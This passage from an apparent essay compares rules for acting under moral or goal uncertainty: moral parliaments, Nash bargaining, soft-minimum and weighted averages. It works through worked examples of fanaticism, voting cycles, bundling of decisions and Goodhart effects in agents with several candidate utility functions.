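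In approval voting, delegates vote for every option they find acceptable. Linguine gets 50 votes, pork pie 40 and curry 30. In range voting, delegates give each option a score, and the option with the highest total wins. If delegates score honestly on a common scale, an option's total is its credence-weighted average score multiplied by the number of delegates. Newberry and Ord expect curry to win because much more is plausibly at stake for the views that object to pork or clams than for Human Welfare. Without a common scale, the parliament could require each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1, which gives the rescaled average, an alternative to Nash bargaining.

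The soft-minimum and the Nash product also fit this scheme, since each is a credence-weighted average of transformed utilities. In a range vote, the soft-minimum's choice would win if delegates reported −exp(−βu) as their scores, and the Nash product's choice would win if they reported log(u − d).

"Moral parliament" therefore refers to a family of rules, and we can predict little about what an agent will do just from knowing that it uses one. Newberry and Ord accept that specifying the best parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. They still think people may find it easier to imagine a debate among delegates than to calculate a weighted average across theories that don't share a scale.

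### Going round in circles

Suppose three theories have equal credence and rank three options like this:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | X | Y | Z |
| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Worst | Z | X | Y |

Two thirds of the delegates prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Negotiation can't help if the delegates vote on each pair in isolation, because there are only two options and nothing to trade.

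An agent with these preferences would pay a small fee to swap Z for Y, another to swap Y for X, and a third to swap X for Z. It would then have Z again, having paid three fees. Newberry and Ord call this kind of inconsistency a major theoretical defect, but they also regard it as almost unavoidable if theories with tiny credences and enormous stakes are to be kept from dominating decisions.

Hänni and Popper (2023) use Harsanyi's theorem to argue that any rational procedure for moral uncertainty must choose as if it were maximising some weighted sum of the theories' utilities. A parliament that votes afresh on each pair of options can't always do this, because its votes can form a cycle, which maximising a weighted sum never produces. A parliament that meets only once could do it if it can choose any lottery over the agent's possible plans and its choice leaves no Pareto improvement available.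 Its choice then has the highest weighted sum for some set of weights, so the negotiation in effect chooses the weights.

### One decision or two

Meeting only once is easier to recommend than to do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how much the timing can matter with the case of Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense moral theory. In each cell, the utilitarian value comes first:

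| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common sense slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes the killing.

If Jenny applies Nash bargaining to each choice separately, with each theory's worst outcome as the fallback, she tosses a fair coin both times. Each of the four outcomes has a one in four chance, and the expected value is zero on both theories. She might kill someone and neglect extinction risk, which both theories rate at −9. If she considers the choices together, each theory can concede the choice it cares less about. She lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories. A parliament with 50 delegates for each theory does no better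 than separate bargaining if it votes on each choice separately, because each vote is a tie.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Bargaining once over every choice Jenny will ever make would be ideal but is impossible, and they think any smaller bundle is arbitrary. The weighted average avoids the problem, provided the theories share a scale and the values of the separate choices add up. Under it, Jenny would let the two die and reduce extinction risk whether she made the choices together or apart. If she rescaled each theory's utilities separately for each choice, both choices would be ties again.

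The soft-minimum has a similar problem, because the shares it assigns depend on the size of the budget. If the agent in the well-being example received its 100 units in ten instalments and ignored what it had already spent, C would get nothing at β = 0.1. In the same example, Nash bargaining from a fallback of zero divides every instalment in the same proportions, so bundling makes no difference to the result.

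Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that there is a natural size for the bundle. A theory of moral uncertainty is supposed to help someone who is deciding what to do, so the options should be the plans that person can decide on now. They call this view *decisionism*. Jenny can easily settle both of her choices now, so she should bundle them and get the good compromise, but she doesn't have to bargain over the rest of her life because she can't settle all of that now.

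This answer works well for Jenny as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe her, but it doesn't help if she learns about the $1 million only after deciding whether to kill the one, because by then the delegates for common sense have nothing left to trade. It also means that the right choice could differ between two agents with the same credences and opportunities, only because one can plan further ahead.

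Newberry and Ord also leave it to common sense how many decisions to bundle together. They admit that a parliament that decides one issue at a time can make a sequence of choices that every theory ranks below some other sequence.

### The Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool lets users change the decision rule while keeping the delegates fixed. Each delegate has a worldview, which the tool represents as a list of weights on things that might matter, such as benefits to children, benefits to future people and personal autonomy. Experts score how much each project provides of these things, and the tool combines the weights and scores into each delegate's utility for each project.

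Clatterbuck and colleagues tested the healthcare version on a local government with a grant to spend on fighting COVID-19. The five projects were air filters in schools, enforcement of mask mandates, antiviral drugs for hospitals, vaccine research and a campaign to increase vaccination. The six delegates had different worldviews and included a utilitarian, a libertarian and a "social engineer" who wanted to transform healthcare for future generations.

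| Method | What it recommended |
|---|---|
| Likeliest theory | No answer, because all six worldviews were tied |
| Weighted average | Everything to vaccine research |
| Strict minimum | A nearly even division among the projects |
| Approval voting | Vaccine research and the vaccination campaign |
| Borda voting (points for each place in a ranking) | The vaccination campaign |
| Marketplace and Nash bargaining | A wide spread, with nothing for mask mandates |

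The tool's eighth method is ranked-choice voting, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest project and transfers its votes.

Vaccine research won under the weighted average because the utilitarian and the social engineer valued it so highly. The vaccination campaign won the Borda vote because every delegate ranked it at least fairly high. Only half of the delegates approved of the option that won under approval voting.

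When Clatterbuck and colleagues added more utilitarians and social engineers, nearly all the methods moved towards vaccine research. The bargaining methods moved less, because the other worldviews still controlled part of the budget. When the projects had diminishing returns, every method divided the money more evenly, so some of the disagreement between methods comes from assuming that the hundredth dollar does as much good as the first.

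The six delegates were hypothetical, and Clatterbuck and colleagues assumed that all five projects were on the same scale, so these results offer little guidance on how to spend a real grant. But they show that the choice of rule can matter a great deal even when nobody disputes the credences or the utilities. The tool also adds up a project's good and bad features, which doesn't suit views with absolute prohibitions, such as No Pork in Kira's parliament. And apart from Nash bargaining, its methods have delegates vote without making deals first.

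### Nash voting and variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman had earlier built voting into agents that learn by trial and error. They tested these agents on small grid versions of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley is heading for X people and the agent can divert it towards one person instead. Under the utilitarian theory, the agent loses a point for each person harmed. Under the deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, it loses points only for harm that its own actions cause.

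The first rule, *Nash voting*, is named after the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy, and is unrelated to the Nash product. Each theory's delegate is a learning program, and all delegates start every episode with the same budget of votes. At each step, they spend votes for or against the available actions. The agent weights each delegate's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. The delegates learn by competing with one another, so they can save votes for later or use them tactically.

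*Variance voting* removes the tactics by calculating the votes directly:

vote = p × (Q − average Q) / spread

Here Q is the total future value, according to one theory, of taking an action and then continuing under the agent's compromise policy. The average is over the available actions. The spread, a standard deviation, measures how much the actions typically differ in value on that theory across all the situations the agent meets. Once the spreads have stabilized, the formula gives a weighted average in which each theory's weight is its credence divided by its spread.

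| Task | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| One trolley, X people at risk | The likelier theory wins, whatever X is | Diverts the trolley more readily as X rises |
| A compromise is available | Virtually never chooses it | Chooses it when the credences are similar |
| A disastrous extra option | No effect | Often stops diverting the trolley |

Nash voting ignored X because each delegate could influence only one decision and so spent its whole budget of votes on it, however little was at stake. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems in each episode and kept the second X unknown during the first problem, the delegates sometimes saved votes for the second problem if the first was minor. Saving votes in this way is a simple version of the trading between motions that Kira's parliament needs.

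In the compromise task, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people or do nothing. These are worth −1, −2 and −X on the utilitarian theory, and −4, −1 and 0 on the deontological one. Suppose X is 10 and the two theories have equal credence. If we calculate the spread from this choice alone, diverting the trolley gets a total vote of about 0.49, compared with −0.21 for doing nothing and −0.27 for pushing the man.

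The disastrous option was a "doomsday" action worth −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Neither theory would recommend it, but including it greatly increased the utilitarian spread, which shrank the utilitarian vote on everything else. With X at 10 and the spread again calculated from the one choice, the parliament diverts the trolley only if the credence in utilitarianism is just over 50% without the doomsday action, or about 77% with it. The hopeless rat study changed Abdullah's grant in much the same way.

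Ecoffet and Lehman connect these failures to Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem implies that a voting rule that doesn't use chance can't both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, unless one voter always gets their way. Variance voting respects unanimous preferences but can be affected by irrelevant options. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting ignores irrelevant options but can violate unanimous preferences, though they didn't prove it.

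Ecoffet and Lehman also found that if each theory's budget equals its credence, dividing a theory into versions can increase its total vote. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of a theory's budget, and utilitarianism has a budget of 0.6 and deontology 0.4. Utilitarianism can then cast a vote of 0.77 and deontology one of 0.63. If someone divides deontology into two versions with budgets of 0.2 each, the versions can cast 0.45 each, or 0.89 together, and deontology wins. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards.

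The experiments were small, with a single training run for each result, and Nash voting was often unstable. In a further test, Ecoffet and Lehman retrained the Nash voting delegates without telling them which of several theories they would face, and the agent then sometimes chose the compromise. As with Newberry and Ord's imaginary lottery, delegates became more willing to compromise when they lacked the information they needed to win outright.

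## When one candidate dominates the outcome

A rule for combining candidates is of little use if one candidate ends up settling every decision. This can happen in five ways:

- A candidate's utilities are on an inflated scale, so its gains look enormous.
- It has a majority of the credence.
- It is hard to satisfy, so it always looks neglected.
- It has a comfortable fallback, so it loses little if there is no deal.
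- It is on the list several times under different names.

Some dominance is fine. If an agent is 99% sure of one reading of its goal, that reading should usually win. Dominance is worrying when a candidate has far more influence than its credence warrants, or when a slim majority has all the influence.

### Changing a candidate's scale

Suppose someone multiplies or divides all of C's utilities by ten in the well-being example, where C has a credence of 0.1. The table shows how many of the 100 units then go to C's programme:

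| Rule | C's utility ÷ 10 | Unchanged | C's utility × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Nash product | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Soft-minimum, β = 0.1 | 20.9 | 23.7 | 5.6 |
| Soft-minimum, β = 1 | 77.1 | 32.4 | 4.8 |
| Strict minimum | 83.3 | 33.3 | 4.8 |

The average gives C the whole budget once the multiplier passes 6. Under the minimum rules, inflation reduces C's share because it makes C look well served.

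Under minimum rules, a candidate that is hard to satisfy can dominate the outcome. If C's utility is a tenth as large, C needs ten units of budget for every one that A or B needs, and the strict minimum keeps allocating budget to C until all three utilities are equal. With a soft-minimum at β = 0.1, the rescaling has little net effect, because C's lower utility gives it more weight but each unit spent on C also achieves less. If C's utility is a thousandth as large, the agent spends nothing on C at β = 0.1, but at β = 1 it spends 83 units to raise C's utility by less than 0.1.

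The Nash product is scale invariant, so C gets 10 units in every column. C would also have 10 of the 100 seats in a parliament, whatever C's scale. An agent can also keep differences in scale from distorting the weighted average by first rescaling every candidate to the same range or variance.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, use rescaling to stop a theory with very low credence from blocking decisions. Their agent has 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a view on which different people's well-being can't be compared. On that view, saving a hundred lives is neither better nor worse than curing someone else's headache. The agent could fill in the missing comparison with every possible pair of numbers and act only if the verdict never changed. But some pairs value curing the headache at a trillion, which changes the verdict even at 0.01% credence. If the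 agent first gives each completed version of the view the same variance as utilitarianism, that value shrinks to the scale of utilitarianism's own stakes, and saving the hundred lives wins.

### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

*Fanaticism* means letting a candidate with tiny credence decide the outcome because it claims enormous stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. But about 10^19 insects are alive at any time, so even a very small credence that they can suffer makes their expected suffering enormous. She devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them, while being almost sure that this achieves nothing. (The paper says that insects outnumber humans by 11 or 12 orders of magnitude. The true figure is about 9, which doesn't affect the argument.)

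If concern for insects were a separate candidate with a credence of one in a million, a Nash agent with $10,000 to divide and a fallback of zero would give it one cent. But Heiyau is unsure about a fact, namely whether insects are sentient. If all her candidates count suffering wherever it occurs, each one already includes the small chance of insect sentience in its expected utility. They might then all rank insects first, leaving nothing to bargain over. Nash bargaining would not prevent this, because it limits fanaticism only between candidates, not within them.

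Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is unsure which theory is right. The donor is extremely confident in giving to the Against Malaria Foundation but has a sliver of credence in a religion on which another charity saves souls from eternal damnation. Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that bargaining avoids fanaticism here, partly because the Nash solution doesn't depend on the scale of each theory's utilities. This scale independence prevents a theory from gaining influence by using bigger numbers for everything, but not by rating one option many times better than another.

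Suppose an option would halve everyone else's gains and benefit a candidate with 1% credence. If the option multiplies that candidate's gain by k, the Nash product rises only when

k^0.01 × (1/2)^0.99 > 1

so k has to exceed 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29. For a candidate with 10% credence, a factor of just over 2^9 = 512 is enough.

A candidate's gain can easily grow by a factor of 2^99 if it starts close enough to zero. Suppose one option gives the 99% candidate a gain of 100 and the 1% candidate a gain of 10^−30, while another gives them 50 and 1. If the agent has to pick one of these, it picks the second, which halves the likely candidate's gain to raise the unlikely candidate's gain from almost zero to 1.

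Lotteries remove most of this problem. If the agent can mix the two options, it takes the second with a probability of only 2%, and the likely candidate's expected gain is 99. More generally, as long as no option puts anyone below the fallback, the Nash rule gives each candidate at least its credence times its best attainable gain. A small shift towards a candidate's favourite option changes the logarithm of the Nash product at a rate of at least

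p × (best gain / current gain) − 1

This is positive whenever the current gain is less than p times the best gain, so the agent would keep shifting. A 1% candidate can therefore reduce a 99% candidate's gain by at most 1% of its best gain. This limit does not hold for an agent that applies the logarithm to each outcome separately. A mixture never scores higher than the better of its two parts, so that agent takes the option worth 50 and 1.

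The soft-minimum limits the loss to other candidates that one candidate's gain can justify, however large the gain. Because exp(−βu) never drops below zero, even an infinite gain can only remove one candidate's term from the sum. Suppose every candidate starts at 50 and β = 0.1. An option that gives the 1% candidate a trillion units is worth taking only if each of the others loses less than −10 × log 0.99, or about 0.1 units. Under the weighted average, the same gain would justify a loss of billions. The limit is higher when the unlikely candidate starts with a low utility. If it starts at 0 and the others at 50, a gain of a trillion units can justify a loss of up to 9.2 units for each of them.

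A large loss to an unlikely candidate can lower the soft-minimum without limit. An option worth 50 to the 99% candidate and −100 to the 1% candidate has a weighted average of 48.5, but its soft-minimum is about −54, so the agent would prefer an option worth 0 to both. The Nash rule is even stricter, since it rejects any option that puts a candidate below its fallback, however unlikely that candidate is. In a parliament of 100, the 1% candidate has one delegate, who has no comparable veto.

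### When an unlikely candidate has the better fallback

The standing order that raised A's budget from 60 units to 76 was a mild case of dominance through the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when the effect is strong enough to give an unlikely theory complete control. Suppose the likely candidate has credence p₁ and prefers option a₁, the unlikely one has credence p₂ and prefers a₂, and the agent can choose either option or any lottery over them. The Nash rule selects a₂ for certain when

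p₂ / p₁ > (L₁ / G₁) × (G₂ / L₂)

Here L is the difference in a candidate's utility between the two options, and G is its utility gain from a₂ over its fallback. The right-hand side is small when a₂ improves hugely on the fallback for the likely candidate (large G₁) but only modestly for the unlikely candidate (small G₂).

For example, let the credences be 99% and 1%, and let a₁ be worth 10 and 0 to the two candidates and a₂ be worth 0 and 10. If the unlikely candidate's fallback is 0, the result depends on the likely candidate's fallback as follows:

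| Likely candidate's fallback | Chance of a₂ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| −90 | 10% |
| −490 | 50% |
| −990 or lower | 100% |

In the last row, the likely candidate still gets 99% of its best gain, but that gain is measured from a fallback of −1,000. Going 99% of the way from there to 10 only brings its utility to −0.1, and a₂ gives it slightly more than that.

The unlikely candidate's fallback matters too. If it would also lose 10 units without a deal, the likely candidate's fallback has to be below −1,980 before the Nash rule chooses a₂ with certainty. If it would instead get 9 of its 10 units without a deal, and the likely candidate's fallback were 0, any agreement would have to give a₂ at least a 90% chance, and the Nash rule would give it 90.1%.

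Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it is unclear whether their condition holds in the real-life cases that raise worries about fanaticism. This depends on how the agent chooses the disagreement point, which is a reason to choose it carefully. If the disagreement point is each candidate's worst available outcome, adding a third option worth −1,000 to the likely candidate and 0 to the 1% candidate gives control to the 1% candidate, even though nobody would ever choose that option. If the disagreement point is instead a lottery over the candidates' favourite options, the likely candidate gets at least 9.9.

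### A majority of 51%

The Nash rule protects a large minority as well as a small one. Suppose only two candidates share the budget of 100 units, and each has its own programme. The less likely candidate gets:

| Its credence | Weighted average | Nash product | Soft-minimum, β = 0.1 | Strict minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0 | 49 | 49.8 | 50 |
| 10% | 0 | 10 | 39.0 | 50 |
| 1% | 0 | 1 | 27.0 | 50 |
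| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1 | 15.5 | 50 |

Under the average, a candidate with a lead of just two percentage points in credence gets the whole budget. The soft-minimum can instead give too much to unlikely candidates. At β = 0.1, it gives more than a quarter of the budget to a candidate that the agent is 99% sure is wrong.

A parliament in which the option with the most votes wins has the same weakness as the average, which is why Newberry and Ord have their delegates believe in a lottery. Suppose 51 delegates prefer an option worth 10 to them and 0 to the other 49, who prefer one worth 0 and 10. A compromise worth 7 to both sides may or may not be available:

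| How the delegates vote | With the compromise | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| They know the most votes will win | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| They believe in a lottery, but the most votes win | 7 and 7 | 10 and 0 |
| They believe in a lottery, and the agent holds one | 7 and 7 | 5.1 and 4.9 on average |

Without a compromise, a minority theory can lose even when it has far more at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine an agent with 51% credence in a theory on which A is slightly better than B and 49% credence in one on which A is enormously worse. An agent that follows its likeliest theory chooses A. Newberry and Ord's parliament also chooses A if this is its only motion, because the minority has no other votes to trade and A wins by 51 to 49. The credence-weighted average of the utilities would favor B, provided the two theories share a scale.

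### The same candidate under several names

Listing a candidate twice doesn't change the result under most of these rules if the agent divides its credence between the copies. In both the average and the soft-minimum, the copies' terms add up to the original term. Copies never change the strict minimum, and they don't change the Nash product when its exponents are credences.

If we follow only the most likely theory, the outcome can depend on how theories are divided, because a theory split into several versions may no longer be the most likely one. Newberry and Ord argue that their parliament avoids this problem because delegates vote as individuals. If 90 delegates are utilitarians and 10 are egoists, it makes no difference whether the 90 represent one theory or ten versions of it, as long as they agree about the choice.

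Their parliament could still fail if the versions disagreed slightly. Suppose each version gives its own favourite option 1, the other versions' favourites 0.99 and the egoist's favourite 0. The utilitarian delegates believe that a lottery weighted by votes will decide the outcome, so they expect a 90% chance of some utilitarian option however they divide their votes. Uniting behind one version's favourite would make the other nine versions slightly worse off, so those versions have no reason to do it. But the agent then counts 10 votes for the egoist option and 9 for each utilitarian option, and the egoist option wins. Ranked-choice voting in the final count would prevent this, because votes for eliminated utilitarian options would pass to the remaining ones.

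Minimum rules also have trouble with variants that are not exact copies. Suppose we divide C into ten versions with a credence of 0.01 each, and each version needs its own programme. The Nash rule gives them 1 unit each, so their total is still 10. The strict minimum gives them 83.3 units in total, and the soft-minimum at β = 1 gives them 77.1. These are the same figures as when we divided C's utility by ten, because it again takes ten units of spending to achieve what one unit did before.

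None of these rules can correct credences that are already distorted by duplicate candidates. If a designer lists "reported satisfaction", "survey score" and "self-rated happiness" alongside autonomy and freedom from suffering, and gives all five equal credence, one idea gets 60% of the total credence because it is listed under three names.

### Should an agent resist fanaticism?

Kaczmarek and colleagues count resistance to fanaticism as a virtue of their theory, though they acknowledge that philosophers haven't settled the matter. Heiyau's behaviour does look like a mistake, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also describe cases in which the less likely view should arguably win because its stakes are higher. For example, someone might have 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% that it is as bad as cannibalism, and only slightly prefer the taste of meat. Skipping the meat seems sensible,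 but Nash bargaining over that meal alone, with each view's worst outcome as its fallback, gives a 60% chance of eating it.

Even a candidate with very low credence sometimes seems to deserve enough weight to dominate the outcome. For example, a person who is almost certain of consequentialism may still be right to refuse to kill someone for a slightly greater good.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show that refusing to be fanatical also has a drawback. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like an improvement. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and you die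 that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness: however good a sure payoff is, and however tiny a probability is, some finite payoff at that probability is better.
- Timidity: there are cases where no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

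If a theory isn't timid, some swap is always worth accepting. If it is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

Suppose every candidate values each extra year at one unit and death at zero. The weighted average accepts all 50,000 swaps because each one makes the expected number of years almost ten times larger. The ordinary Nash rule also accepts them all, because it starts from each candidate's expected utility. A soft-minimum agent that applies its exponential to each outcome at β = 0.1 stops at 100 years and turns down a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years, although every candidate prefers that ticket. An agent that applies the logarithm to each outcome, with death as the fallback, refuses the first swap because any chance of death makes the score minus infinity.

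A parliament of delegates who maximise expected years would also accept every swap. It resists fanaticism only between theories, and doing so makes voting cycles possible. Newberry and Ord, citing Beckstead's earlier work, consider this drawback almost unavoidable, though they also suggest exploring timid methods.

The soft-minimum is a method of that kind, and Beckstead and Thomas raise a strong objection to timidity. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. On a timid theory, a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large, might be no better. But the machine would clearly be better if it saved 10,000 lives when it worked, except for one time in a hundred when it saved only 999. Each further step multiplies the main payoff by ten and takes one life from the bad case. After 1,000 steps in total, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and saves no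 one in the bad case. Every step was an improvement, so anyone who accepts the timid theory has to reject either one of the steps or transitivity.

Timid theories can also make a choice depend on things the agent can't affect. If C's utility includes 100 units of good that already exist in a distant galaxy, the soft-minimum at β = 0.1 treats C as well served and gives it none of the budget.

Recklessness also has strange results. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak assumptions, a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff. They imagine a future civilisation that could build a utopia. Although it is almost certain that infinite value is impossible, it spends nearly everything on researching infinite payoffs and continues as long as any doubt remains.

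An agent can't easily avoid recklessness by giving reckless theories very low credence. Beckstead and Thomas point out that Harsanyi's theorem applies here too. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions maximises a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with positive weights. If even one of those functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, however small that function's weight is. The argument doesn't need a common scale. The soft-minimum agent that stopped at 100 years avoided recklessness only by overruling all its candidates.

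The case for resisting fanaticism is stronger when the candidates are versions of one goal than when they are rival moral theories. Versions of one goal agree about familiar outcomes, so they can disagree about an enormous utility only when the outcome is unfamiliar and the agent has no past cases to check that utility against.

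## How far each rule limits Goodhart effects

How well a rule limits Goodhart effects depends on the agent's candidate utility functions. The true utility function may be one of them, it may be missing but resemble some of them, or every candidate may leave out something that matters.

### If the true utility function is on the list

If one of the candidates is right but the agent can't tell which, it is safest to leave none of them very badly off. The Nash rule gives each candidate at least its credence times its best gain, where the best gain is the most it could gain from options that leave no candidate below its fallback.

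The earlier argument about small shifts covers this case too. Let x be the Nash solution, y any option that leaves no candidate below its fallback, and g a candidate's gain. Suppose the agent used a lottery to give y a small probability. The logarithm of the Nash product would then change at the rate

Σ p g(y) / g(x) − 1

This can't be positive, because x has the largest product. So

Σ p g(y) / g(x) ≤ 1

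No term in the sum is negative, so each is at most 1. Candidate j's gain at x is therefore at least p times its gain at y. Taking y to be the best of these options for j gives the guarantee.

The soft-minimum has a different guarantee. Let v be the highest utility that the agent can give to every candidate at once. The option that achieves this scores at least v, so the agent's chosen option x does too, which means that

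Σ p exp(−βu(x)) ≤ exp(−βv)

Each term must again satisfy the inequality by itself. Taking logarithms for candidate j gives

u(x) ≥ v − ln(1/p) / β

This argument doesn't need lotteries. In the well-being example, v is 33.3, and the guarantees compare with the actual results as follows:

| Candidate | Nash guarantee | Nash result | Soft-minimum guarantee, β = 0.1 | Soft-minimum result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
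| A | 60 | 60 | 28.2 | 41.6 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 21.3 | 34.7 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10.3 | 23.7 |

The weighted average doesn't guarantee B or C any utility, and neither gets any. If all utilities run from 0 to 100, it guarantees A at least 33.3, but only because A has more than half the credence.

Halving C's credence halves its Nash guarantee but lowers its soft-minimum guarantee by 6.9 units at β = 0.1. The soft-minimum guarantees nothing to a candidate with a credence below about 3.6%.

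The guarantees matter most when one candidate recommends something harmful. Suppose a high-pressure campaign to raise reported satisfaction gives A 10 units of utility for every unit spent but costs C 5:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 1,000 | 0 | −500 |
| Nash product, fallback of zero | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Soft-minimum, β = 0.1 | 52.0 | 39.9 | 28.9 |
| Strict minimum | 38.5 | 38.5 | 38.5 |

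If C is the true goal, the averaging agent causes a disaster. The Nash agent also runs the campaign, but spends only 10 units on it and 60 on C's programme, which more than makes up for the harm. A is guaranteed 60% of 167 rather than of 1,000, because A can't get more than 167 without pushing C below its fallback.

The Nash guarantee applies to expected utility. In the original example, a lottery that gives the whole budget to A, B or C with chances of 60%, 30% and 10% meets it exactly, but leaves C with nothing 90% of the time. A soft-minimum agent that applies its exponential to each outcome protects C more reliably. At β = 0.1 it never accepts more than a 36% chance of leaving C with nothing, because each such outcome adds its probability times 0.1 to a sum that can't exceed exp(−3.33), or about 0.036.

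In a parliament that really uses proportional chances voting, C's ten delegates can always give C's favourite option a 10% chance. This guarantees C an expected utility of 10 as long as no option is worth less than zero to C. But if the campaign is available and there are no deals, A's 60 delegates vote for it and C's expected utility is −290. Newberry and Ord's agent doesn't hold the lottery, so C can't count on the 10% chance.

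### Diminishing returns

The protection these rules give can lose some utility when the most likely candidate is right, and Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, questions whether it is worth that loss. The essay describes a robot that can earn reward in a left square under one reward function, or in a right square under another. The robot assigns a slightly higher probability to the first function, so it goes left and stays there forever.

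Armstrong points out that both reward functions would have favoured this policy before anyone knew which would turn out to be more likely, even though it looks like a Goodhart effect. Going back and forth would only waste turns. Similarly, if two candidates are competing for 100 units, an even chance of getting them all is worth the same as a certain 50.

Diminishing returns change this. If each candidate's utility is the square root of the units spent on it, the even chance is worth 5 and the certain 50 units are worth about 7.1. Armstrong thinks we fear Goodhart effects partly because we know our values have diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship but no fun isn't as good as one with both. On this view, the designer should build diminishing returns into the candidate utility functions and then average them.

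A reader objected that the exact shape of the returns may be hard to infer, and that slowly diminishing versions will dominate if the agent averages over the possibilities. The objection is a serious one. Suppose the agent in the well-being example gives equal credence to square-root and linear returns for every candidate:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, certain of square roots | 78 | 20 | 2 |
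| Average, unsure of the shape | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| The same, after rescaling both shapes to run from 0 to 1 | 93.6 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Nash product of the unscaled averages | 61 | 30 | 9 |

Armstrong replied that the agent should rescale the versions, but rescaling here recovers less than a third of B's share. The Nash rule gives nearly the same split whichever shape is right, so it suits a designer who expects returns to diminish but doesn't know how fast.

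Armstrong also uses rescaling to address another problem, which resembles the winner's curse in auctions. An agent that averages many reward functions puts most of its effort into the ones that happen to be easy to satisfy, but the true goal may be a demanding one, such as human flourishing. Armstrong thinks it is harder to fix the problem that learning methods tend to favour simple reward functions, so the true one may get too little credence or be missing altogether.

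### Candidates that conflict

Hedging between candidate utility functions loses little value when some options score well on all of them. *When Goodharting is optimal* describes this in terms of the Pareto boundary, the set of options that cannot be improved under one candidate without doing worse under another. A small error in the credences moves the outcome only a little if the boundary is rounded, but can move it from one extreme to the other if the boundary is flat.

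The worst cases are antagonistic goals, such as keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering. Suppose two candidates have credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and whatever the first gains the second loses, up to 100 units:

| Rule | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 100 | −100 |
| Nash product, fallback of −100 for each | 20 | −20 |
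| Soft-minimum, β = 0.1 | 2 | −2 |
| Nash product, fallback of 0 for each | 0 | 0 |

Maximizing the average gives the highest expected utility, at 20, but also a 40% chance of the worst possible result. When candidate utility functions are direct opposites, compromising between them mostly means doing nothing. The soft-minimum and the Nash rule with a fallback of zero therefore avoid that risk but lose nearly all of the expected gain.

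### Vetoes without the true utility function

The guarantees for the candidate utility functions also hold for any weighted average of them. If the true goal is half B and half C, for example, the Nash agent guarantees it at least 20. The guarantees don't automatically extend to a true utility function that is neither on the list nor a weighted average of the candidates.

A commenter on Demski's essay suggested a looser condition: the true preferences need not be on the list if every option vetoed under them is also vetoed under some candidate. Demski thought this might be turned into a formal argument. Such an argument would be useful because Bayesian methods often rely on *realisability*, the assumption that at least one hypothesis on the list is true. Demski considers that assumption unrealistic, since an agent is a small part of a world far more complicated than any hypothesis it can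 write down.

A railway example from Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, is useful for testing which rules respect a veto. An agent controls two switches at a junction, and the trains crash if both turn. One faulty candidate is right about everything except the crash, which it rates as perfect. Suppose the agent has 95% credence in that candidate and 5% in another faulty one, which recognises that a crash is terrible but wrongly loves making train 1 turn:

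| Result | True value | Likely candidate | Unlikely candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Under the weighted average, the agent crashes the trains, because crashing scores 0.95 and sending them straight scores 0.90. It also crashes them under the parliament, because the five delegates who object have nothing to offer the other 95. The agent sends both trains straight under the strict minimum, and under the soft-minimum if β is above about 1.4. It also sends them straight under the Nash product with a fallback of zero, if it has to pick one setting.

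With lotteries, the Nash agent's choice depends on the fallback:

| Fallback for both candidates | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0% |

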